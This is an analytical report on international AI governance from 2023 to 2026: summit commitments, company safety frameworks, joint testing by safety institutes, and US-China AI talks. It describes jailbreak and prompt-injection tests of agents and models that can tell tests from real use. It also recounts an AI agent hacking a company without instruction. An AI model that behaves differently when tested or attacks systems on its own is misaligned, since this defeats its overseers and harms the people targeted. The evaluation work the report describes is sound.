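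The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Although the summits had become broader in scope, the report concentrated on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects the first edition had covered, such as copyright, privacy and environmental damage.

They also reported new evidence that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability that would appear later. They added that several companies had released models with extra safeguards during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons.

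Whether governments use the report is much less certain. In Seoul, the leaders of the smaller group said they intended such assessments to "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". Political scientists would call that learning, and a single account of the evidence should make it easier. But neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions the report, and no law or agreement covered so far can be traced to it. On the ladder of achievement, the report is a very good shared text, written by scientists rather than governments. It has probably also made information about risks easier for smaller governments to find. The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel.

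### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, most of them American, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. The copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, also lists Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Zhipu therefore made a commitment about severe risks at a summit where the Chinese government did not endorse the ministers' statement.

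Each company was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework would work in a fixed order:

- The company assesses a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
- It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explains how it chose them, and checks how close its models come.
- It describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below those thresholds, including protection for unreleased model weights.
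- It decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard is good enough, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work and to be open about it, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit would justify.

The companies' promise not to develop or deploy a model is the strongest made at these summits, but each company chooses the threshold at which it applies. The commitments were meant to limit that choice by saying that thresholds should draw on advice from home governments and "align with relevant international agreements" that those governments had joined. Ministers never produced the common thresholds they had planned, so the companies had no agreed limit on frontier models to align with. Bengio welcomed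 the commitments but told Tech Monitor (2024) that regulation would have to accompany them.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

Four more companies joined just before the Paris summit, when the UK government updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Ten came from the original 16 signatories and two from the newcomers Nvidia and Magic. METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, later showed the same twelve. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories still had none, and IBM had only summarised its existing practices. The missing frameworks matter because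 some of these companies publish their models' weights, which nobody can withdraw after release.

Not all twelve frameworks resulted from the summit, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one, a possibility the UK government's announcement had acknowledged. The other nine are reasonable evidence of spread, because their content was similar, most of the companies had signed a text that described it, and they published close to a common deadline. METR had earlier found that the first three companies all used capability thresholds, which identify abilities dangerous enough to require stronger protection, and it found in 2025 that the later frameworks had the same components. Some companies might have written a framework anyway to satisfy customers or anticipate regulation, but they would have been less likely to do it at the same time.

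Not all later versions kept the promise to hold back. Meta's framework of February 2025 did, at least on paper, by committing the company to stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce. Under OpenAI's revision of April 2025, the company might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the decision publicly.

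The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do. It does allow a company to change its approach if it publicly explains why, so OpenAI could argue that it had followed the rules. But OpenAI's change brings back the free-riding problem that the commitments might have eased, because one company can use another's lower standard as a reason to lower its own. Publishing a framework also meets the commitments in form without necessarily changing what a company does.

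### Causes of the new institutes and laws

The summits probably affected national institutes more than national laws. Britain already had a government taskforce on frontier AI in the summer of 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute for the Bletchley summit. The summit gave ministers a deadline and an audience for work that had already begun. The United States announced its own institute in the same week. An American delegation was about to attend the summit, so the timing was very unlikely to be a coincidence, though the American government may have been planning something similar anyway.

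Japan founded its AI safety institute in February 2024, and Canada announced funding for one that April. Both had attended the Bletchley summit, and both acted before the Seoul summit in May. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand institutes, which is weaker than a promise to found one and suggests that they were partly endorsing decisions already made at home. South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit and opened its institute that November, is better evidence of that summit's effect. The summits most likely influenced the form of these governments' responses and how quickly they acted, but the rapid improvement of the models was an independent cause of the concern that led them to act.

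Work on the main laws of the period began too early for the summits to have prompted it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. President Biden signed his order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit opened, perhaps with the meeting in mind, but his administration had been preparing it for months.

A later California law has a more plausible connection. Since January 2026 it has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which makes much of the Seoul promise a legal duty. However, Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, had published such frameworks before the Seoul summit, so Californian legislators could have taken the idea from them.

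## The international network of AI safety institutes

The governments that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their AI safety institutes have done so. Their network has carried out three joint testing exercises, which makes it the most practical result of the summits. Its members have tested the same models and published what they learned, which few of the two-country agreements have led to.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

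Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network at the Seoul summit. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), its founding document was the statement of intent that ten countries and the European Union had signed there. In September the American government announced that Kenya would take the last founding place, although two signatories, Germany and Italy, had seemed likely to become members. The ten founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only founder that had not signed the statement, so it took up the idea later than the others, though as part of a plan they were still coordinating.

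Before the first meeting, the think tank IAPS listed several open questions about the network's design in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They included whether to have tiers of membership, a secretariat and joint funding, and whether to admit China or AI companies.

The members met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* describes what they agreed. The American institute became the first chair. The members called the network a "forum" in a joint mission statement and chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways to interpret test results, and including countries at all stages of development. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible,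 but this does not commit any government to assessing a model.

Governments and foundations announced more than 11 million dollars at the same time, mostly for research on AI-generated content, such as fake sexual images and material for fraud. The largest shares for the first year were 3.8 million from the American aid agency USAID, 3 million from the Knight Foundation and 1.8 million from South Korea. South Korea promised that amount for each of four years, which would bring the total to nearly 17 million. The governments planned to spend their shares through their own agencies, so the announcement did not give the network its own budget.

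### A new name and a British coordinator

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the name reflected "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety", which the official explanation doesn't account for. Testing had been one of the network's priorities from the start, and the British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, so politics in both countries probably had some influence.

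Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time. The members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members the network had in 2024.

The United States has remained a member of the network under two administrations, although it took no part in the third testing exercise. The other members went ahead without it, which is the clearest practical advantage the network has shown over an agreement between two countries.

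### The pilot on Llama 3.1

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a small trial before the San Francisco meeting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* presents the trial as a "proof-of-concept" for international testing. The institutes used Llama 3.1 405B, which they could test without Meta's permission because Meta had published its weights.

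Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, lists three standard sets of questions in its summary of the trial: one of school mathematics problems, one that checks whether a model invents answers not found in a given text, and one of academic questions in many languages. The American institute ran the third set in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

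The most useful result, which NIST reported, was that small differences in the institutes' testing methods and in how they had optimised the model could affect the scores. The members therefore had to find out which differences mattered before they could compare results.

### Ten languages in February 2025

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented it in Paris in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Britain was responsible for a part on cyber security and Singapore for a larger part on languages.

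*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the language tests. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. They translated the prompts into nine other languages, though not every prompt into every language. Singapore ran them on two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and then people at the participating institutes graded those in the languages they spoke.

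Human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The report does not identify which model got which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but the gap was never more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Jailbreaks were the worst problem, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 percentage points.

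The grading model disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Most often, the grading model accepted harmful advice because the answer opened with a warning.

Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems. But the main figures come from a single run in each language by Singapore, so they do not show how much two institutes' scores for the same model would differ.

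The Canadian institute found a problem that better testing technique could not solve, because it came from differences in national law. One prompt, meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer would have been legal there. Two institutes may therefore have good reason to grade the same answer differently.

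### Agents in July 2025

The third joint testing exercise covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. The network published the results when it met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). All the members except the United States took part.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Two unnamed models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent read contained a hidden malicious instruction. In a third group, the task was innocent but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a list of messages when one contained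 a password.

The better model behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14 to 35 per cent. These rates were much lower than in the second exercise. Seah and colleagues warn that the models and subjects had changed, but think the results may still show that safety is harder to achieve in agents than in chatbots.

Britain led the cyber security tests. Its institute, the Australian one and the EU's AI Office ran two other models on 119 hacking puzzles. The three institutions began with identical settings, and each then varied different ones. The choice of puzzles affected the success rate most. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop made almost no difference. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of both parts, reports that the agents met faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent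 of the tasks they failed. These faults may have made some scores too low, though a more capable model might have found a way around them.

### How one agent can get three scores

The fraud and leakage tests show how institutes could disagree. Suppose two institutes test the same agent in Korean, starting from the same 156 English tasks.

They must first translate both the tasks and the tools. If a translator changes a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needs, the tool may fail, as happened several times in the exercise. Under the exercise's rules, an agent failed certain harmless tasks if technical problems kept it from completing them, so a translation error could lower a model's safety score.

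A badly designed tool can have the same effect. One simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not accept commands that work on the real site, and agents kept trying to use them. Unrealistic tools also gave some agents a hint that they were in a test. One agent created the requested false personal data while advising the user to handle "such simulations responsibly".

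Test results can also depend on a model's settings, such as temperature, which controls how random its output is. South Korea tried eleven temperatures on one model and found no significant difference in safety. In the cyber security tests, a higher temperature made one model less successful but hardly affected the other, perhaps because the second model's remaining settings already limited its randomness. Judging by the full report, the British summary attributes the decline to the wrong model. If a setting makes no difference for one model, an institute therefore can't assume the same for another.

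The institutes then have to choose a grader. In one task, a user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the grading models wrongly classified the request as innocent. In other tasks, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Human graders failed it because it had partly complied, while some grading models passed it because it had not finished.

The wording of the grading model's instructions matters too. Under the original instructions, the model had to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. France wrote a version under which it had to assess only how the agent had behaved and whether its tools had worked.

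Finally, the institutes have to turn the grades into a percentage. In an invented example, human graders judge the agent safe in 62 tasks and unsafe in 78, and cannot judge the other 16 because of technical faults. The exercise's formula divides the safe results by all 156 tasks, which gives 40 per cent. An institute that leaves out the 16 unclear tasks gets 44 per cent. If it also uses a lenient grading model that marks 16 of the 78 unsafe results as safe, it gets 56 per cent. That model would disagree with people on 11 per cent of the 140 remaining tasks, a lower rate than either of the real grading models had in any language.

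The choice of formula can matter even more when an agent has several attempts at each task. On the larger set of hacking puzzles, the two models solved about half the tasks on some attempts but not others. An institute that counts a task as solved after one success in ten attempts will report a much higher score than an institute that averages all ten.

If institutes agree on all these choices in advance, a difference between two models' scores is more likely to reflect a real difference between the models. The institutes can also divide the work and combine the results, as the network did with its languages. But a shared method can also lead them all to make the same mistake. The grading models were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and ten institutes that relied on the same one could all report the same wrong score.

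### The division of work among members

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in the three exercises. The table lists each institute's main role. The report on the pilot names only the three institutes that led it.

| Member | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cyber security, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
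| Australia | Not named | Ran models | Ran models |
| Britain | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| Canada | Not named | Translation, grading | Translation, grading |
| European Union | Not named | Comments | Ran models |
| France | Not named | New cyber test, grading | New tasks, ran models |
| Japan | Not named | Led, ran models | Translation, grading |
| Kenya | Not named | Grading | New tasks, translation, grading |
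| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| South Korea | Not named | Translation, grading | Ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Comments | Absent |

Only Singapore and Britain led parts of all three joint testing exercises. If either lost funding or interest, the other members would have to replace much of the software and staff time behind the tests.

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. It first graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili, then wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, so that the tests included risks Kenyans had identified. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the rules for grading them. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya could have repeated the tests by itself.

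Kenya has no record of running models, but poverty alone probably doesn't explain this, because Canada, a rich country, has no such record either. The published reports may leave out some of what the smaller participants did, and Canada or Kenya may have preferred to work on languages and analysis. Still, a government that wants to check a new model needs computing power and access to the model, and taking part in the network's exercises did not clearly give Kenya either one.

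### What ten members add to a pair

The best argument for the network's size is that more members can test models in more languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may agree to it in another language, and Britain and the United States could not easily have tested models for fraud in Kiswahili or jailbreaks in Telugu by themselves. Ten members can also try more variations of a test than two, and a method they develop together is more likely to be accepted elsewhere.

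The network has also spread testing tools. The third exercise used British and Singaporean software and an American version of one set of hacking puzzles, although the American institute was absent. The network's 2026 guidance builds on an earlier publication by NIST. These are stronger signs of influence than similar wording in two memoranda, because institutes used another country's work. But the members were already cooperating, so this isn't the uncoordinated spread that political scientists look for.

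The work also led to a smaller project by the institutes of Singapore and South Korea, which in June 2026 published a joint evaluation of how agents leak data in routine use, without being attacked. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) traced the idea to the network's third exercise. The two governments are not known to have their own memorandum on AI safety, so the network produced bilateral cooperation that might otherwise have required a bilateral agreement. Adan and colleagues found no joint test by the whole network after July 2025, so the smaller project may also have replaced the larger exercises.

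### Limits on access and membership

The network has not solved the problem of access to unreleased models. Anyone could download the three models that the institutes named in the first two exercises, and there is no sign that the third exercise included an unreleased one. Each institute still has to arrange early access with each company. Britain has more early access than most members, but it found in September 2026 that the White House could interrupt that access.

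The joint exercises also covered few of the dangers that alarmed governments at Bletchley. They dealt with hacking but not biological or nuclear weapons, as one would expect if governments share their most sensitive tests only with close allies. In a paper for the network, summarised by UK AISI, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon.

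The network also can't require a company to submit a model for testing or act on the results. The EU's AI Office can't transfer its powers under EU law to the other nine members.

China has never been a member of the network. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted its absence in 2024, after China had attended the Bletchley summit. Members can test Chinese models after release if the weights are public, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, but they have no joint arrangement for testing them earlier. Chinese testers also have no say in the testing methods, which gives Chinese developers less reason to accept the results.

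Some researchers in China are interested in such work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2026), a report led from Beijing and Cambridge, called for coordinated evaluations that would produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", which is close to the network's own aim. The report does not represent the Chinese government, but it suggests that researchers on both sides could work on measurement methods before their governments agree on anything more difficult.

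### Measurement before rules

Governments cannot enforce a common limit until they can measure whether a model exceeds it. This is the best defence of the network's emphasis on method, which can look timid when models are improving so quickly. If governments required agents to behave safely in at least half of all tasks, the invented agent above would pass with one grader and fail with another, and its developer would prefer the grader that passed it. The ministers who hoped in Seoul to propose common danger thresholds within months had no agreed way to measure whether a model had crossed them.

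In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points on which the network's members agreed. For example, testers should state their purpose in advance, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, report how uncertain their results are and consider different languages. Later guidance adds advice on choosing tests, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping records. Most of this is ordinary scientific practice, but the o1 and Llama tests showed that institutes could not assume it would be followed.

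The defence is weaker for rules that don't depend on a score. A government can require a developer to report serious accidents, protect its model weights or give testers access before release, even if experts still disagree about how to grade an agent. The European Union adopted its AI Act before the network had met. Measurement may also never seem ready. In February the members were still discussing whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm. By the time they settle that for today's agents, companies will probably have released several new generations of models.

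## The United States and China

China has never belonged to the network of institutes, so it has dealt with the United States on AI directly. Officials from the two countries first held talks on AI in 2024, and Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. So far the two governments have agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and a plan for a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They have usually described their meetings differently, so the points that appear in both accounts are the safest guide to what they agreed.

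### Geneva and Lima in 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The American side called the talks candid and constructive and said it had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Both governments evidently used the meeting partly to complain. They held no second round before Biden left office.

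The presidents achieved more than their officials had. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed that humans, not AI, would make the final decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, according to CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*. Both governments included the principle in their written accounts, in nearly the same words. Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, an American research institute, told CNA that this was the first nuclear agreement of any kind between the two countries. That slightly overstates it, because they had agreed in 1998 not to aim nuclear missiles at each other, but such agreements are rare.

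The principle covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and recommended an immediate response, a president who approved that recommendation a few minutes later would still be complying with what the two countries agreed in Lima.

### Beijing and Washington in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington emphasized deals, while Beijing emphasized the doctrine of a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". The phrase also appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The American side took it from Xi, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit*.

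On AI, the summit seems to have led mainly to more talks. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited it with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". By July the two governments were preparing to discuss the risks of frontier models, along with intellectual property, during Xi's return visit to Washington. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators suspected the Americans wanted the talks out of fear that China was gaining the upper hand.

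On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident channel to Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported the next day that the talks had left out American export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet responded to the proposal. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue between the two countries on AI, apparently not counting Geneva. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as part of wider trade consultations.

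In public, Trump was dismissive. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that on the morning of his 24 September summit with Xi, Trump wrote that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

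Even so, both governments announced the same two results: a channel for incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits. The White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it an "AI Dialogue". The White House claimed that the leaders had also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

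The two leaders' disagreement about what cooperation should include matters more than the names. Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Looser chip controls were among his main requests that week. Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He seems to have wanted warnings from China without giving it any more technology, while Xi wanted the technology as well.

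### Four accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Four accounts of what they agreed about AI differ on important points.

Trump gave the first in an interview with the American broadcaster NBC that day. 張 reported the interview for the Hong Kong news site HK01 in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Trump said both leaders thought it would be good to have some limits on the technology, at least minimal ones. When the interviewer asked what the minimum would be, he said they had not discussed definitions.

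The next day Trump went further and told journalists at the White House that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us". He didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Two months earlier he had rejected new guardrails. The broadcaster linked the change to growing technology outages in the United States, after which Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director. If the outages explain the change, problems at home influenced him more than anything Xi told him.

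Bessent gave a more specific account to the American channel CNBC, also on 20 November. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, as The Straits Times reported, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second.

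Xinhua's account contains neither version. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua reports this as Xi's own view, does not say that Trump agreed, and does not mention weapons or guardrails. Xi may have meant military systems, but he could equally have meant the models that companies sell.

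The military agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how it would work. The agreement is therefore best treated as one minister's report of a conversation until China confirms it.

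If it is real, its value depends on what "involved" means. An officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour, for example, is involved in every strike without really deciding on any of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. He warned that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may simply rely on the machine's recommendation.

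The table sets out what each government reported after the five meetings.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Candid talks; concern about China's misuse of AI | Protest at American restrictions; United Nations should lead |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Practical deals, under the heading of "strategic stability" | A doctrine of "strategic stability" |
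| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" dialogue; incident channel | "AI Dialogue"; incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Undefined "joint guardrails" (Trump); humans involved in major military action (Bessent) | Xi calls for coordination on safety and for human control |

By this measure the two countries have firmly agreed on three things: the nuclear principle, the dialogue and the channel.

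### The incident channel

The channel does not appear to be working yet. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times wrote that the governments had agreed "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, which is weaker than September's wording. Neither government is known to have announced since then that the channel has opened.

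It is also unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. The White House had promised an exchange "by November", which The Korea Times took to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the round may have consisted of the two leaders talking for part of an hour, and specialists from the two countries may not have met.

The two governments still have to settle how to warn each other about AI incidents. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company breaks into a Chinese power company without anyone having told it to. The developer has to notice and inform the US government. Officials there have to decide that the incident is serious enough to report, find the right person in Beijing and send the warning before the Chinese government reacts. Deciding which incidents are serious enough is difficult. Roytburg recalls that OpenAI's models hacked the American AI company Hugging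 Face in the summer of 2026. The incident was serious, but officials might have argued for days about whether an attack on one company was a matter of national security.

The Chinese government then has to believe the warning, even though a state that attacked on purpose might also claim it was an accident. In an invented example, 80 of 100 break-ins by American AI agents are accidents and 20 are deliberate. The American government reports every accident but also passes off half of the deliberate attacks as accidents. China receives 90 warnings, 10 of them false, so a warning lowers the chance that a break-in was deliberate from 20 per cent to 11 per cent.

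Now suppose developers notice only half of the accidents in time. China receives 40 honest warnings and the same 10 false ones. The chance that an incident with a warning was deliberate is 10 in 50, or 20 per cent, which is what China would have assumed without the channel. Fast reporting by companies therefore matters as much as the channel between the governments. The warnings would also be more convincing if they came with evidence that an attacker would not want to hand over, such as the agent's own records. But those records could reveal how the model works, and Trump has said he doesn't want to open American technology to China.

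The two countries' armed forces have a working arrangement for encounters between their ships and aircraft, with agreed rules that they review every year. According to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, their officers met to discuss these encounters in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November. A separate group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the two sides plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. The AI channel has no published rules or named staff. It could perhaps borrow from these military arrangements, because some AI incidents would look like military ones at first.

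A government may close a military channel in the weeks when an accident would be most dangerous, because refusing to talk is the easiest way to show its anger. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks, including those on safety at sea.

### Who first promised human control of nuclear weapons

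The nuclear principle is the best case for testing whether US-China agreements spread, because both governments put it in writing and other countries have taken positions on it, although it predates Biden and Xi's agreement.

In March 2021, a commission on AI and national security set up by Congress recommended that the United States declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it press China and Russia to make the same promise. In a joint 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons.

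The 2022 promise was broader than the one Biden and Xi later made in Lima. The word "informing" extends it to systems that detect an attack and advise leaders how to respond, so the false alarm described above would raise questions about compliance with the 2022 promise but not with the Lima one.

The principle then spread unevenly. The United States put it in a declaration on military AI in February 2023 but removed it from the revised version that other governments endorsed that November. In September 2024, at a summit on military AI in Seoul (separate from the AI summit there in May), about sixty governments endorsed a text with much the same wording as the 2022 paper. China attended but did not endorse the text. Two months later, Xi accepted the narrower principle in Lima.

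The United States and China were therefore endorsing an older principle, which the United States had helped to write. China's acceptance passes most of the tests of spread. It came later, and its content is similar, though less detailed. There is also a visible link, because an American official had said publicly in May 2024 that the United States would welcome such a statement from China and Russia. The last test is whether the two governments act on the principle, which outsiders cannot check because the details of nuclear command are highly secret.

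China would probably have kept humans in control of nuclear weapons whatever the Americans had said, because no leader wants to let a machine start a nuclear war. Its conduct is therefore weak evidence that the principle spread. But this does not explain why Xi endorsed the principle publicly in Lima, two months after his government had turned down the Seoul text, which contained it. China may have objected to other parts of that text, which was much longer and dealt with military AI in general. In Lima, Xi could accept one sentence, as the equal of the American president, without accepting the rest.

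An advantage of two-country talks is that a rival may accept a small part of a long document from the government that matters most to it, even if it refuses to sign the whole document alongside sixty governments. In this case, agreement required dropping the word "informing".

### The General Assembly vote

In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. It called for these systems to stay under human control. More than 110 countries voted for it, and the United States and Russia were among the fewer than ten that voted against it.

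The United States more likely objected to the source and scope of the General Assembly's demand than to human control itself, which it had promised in 2022 and again in 2024. A new administration had taken office before the vote, but it holds much the same view if Bessent described the Shenzhen meeting correctly. Nuclear powers generally resist attempts by the General Assembly to tell them how to manage their arsenals. The resolution also covered whole command systems, including sensors and communications, while the Lima principle covers only the final decision.

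A government that states a principle in its own words can judge for itself whether it complies. A General Assembly resolution is not binding either, but more than a hundred other countries can cite its text against the nuclear powers.

The resolution is also evidence against the idea that Biden and Xi's Lima agreement prompted other countries to follow. It came after the agreement, but its subject was closer to that of the 2022 paper and the Seoul text. Most of the countries that voted for it have no nuclear weapons, so they were setting a standard for others. The two-country principle would spread in a useful sense only if another nuclear power adopted it.

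Russia is the obvious candidate. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to KJZZ, they agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. A sentence about AI would have been one of the easier things to agree on, but there is no sign that they did.

### Shared test methods

Shared testing methods could help before something goes wrong, while warnings and crisis talks help afterwards. Ahead of the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two governments would exchange best practice for pre-release evaluations of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

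The two countries have a practical reason to agree on how to measure a model's ability to attack a network. American officials already make claims about Chinese models. In his CNBC interview, Bessent called some of them "dangerous", said that attackers were using them, and described America's technological lead as the best defence. Chinese officials could easily dismiss this as an excuse for limiting a competitor. If the two governments agreed on a measure, Chinese testers could run the same test and see whether they got the same result. Neither side would have to hand over a model's weights, and the weights of many Chinese models are already public.

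The two countries would have to choose the tests carefully. Sharing a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons can itself reveal something useful to a rival, as Bucknall and colleagues warned, so the exchange would probably have to start with cyber security or with how testers report their results.

It would also need people to carry it out, and neither side has an obvious team. The American centre that tests models still had no permanent leader in November. China has no single government institute like Britain's. Its nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, groups universities, research institutes and other bodies, and outsiders cannot easily tell which of them could speak for the state.

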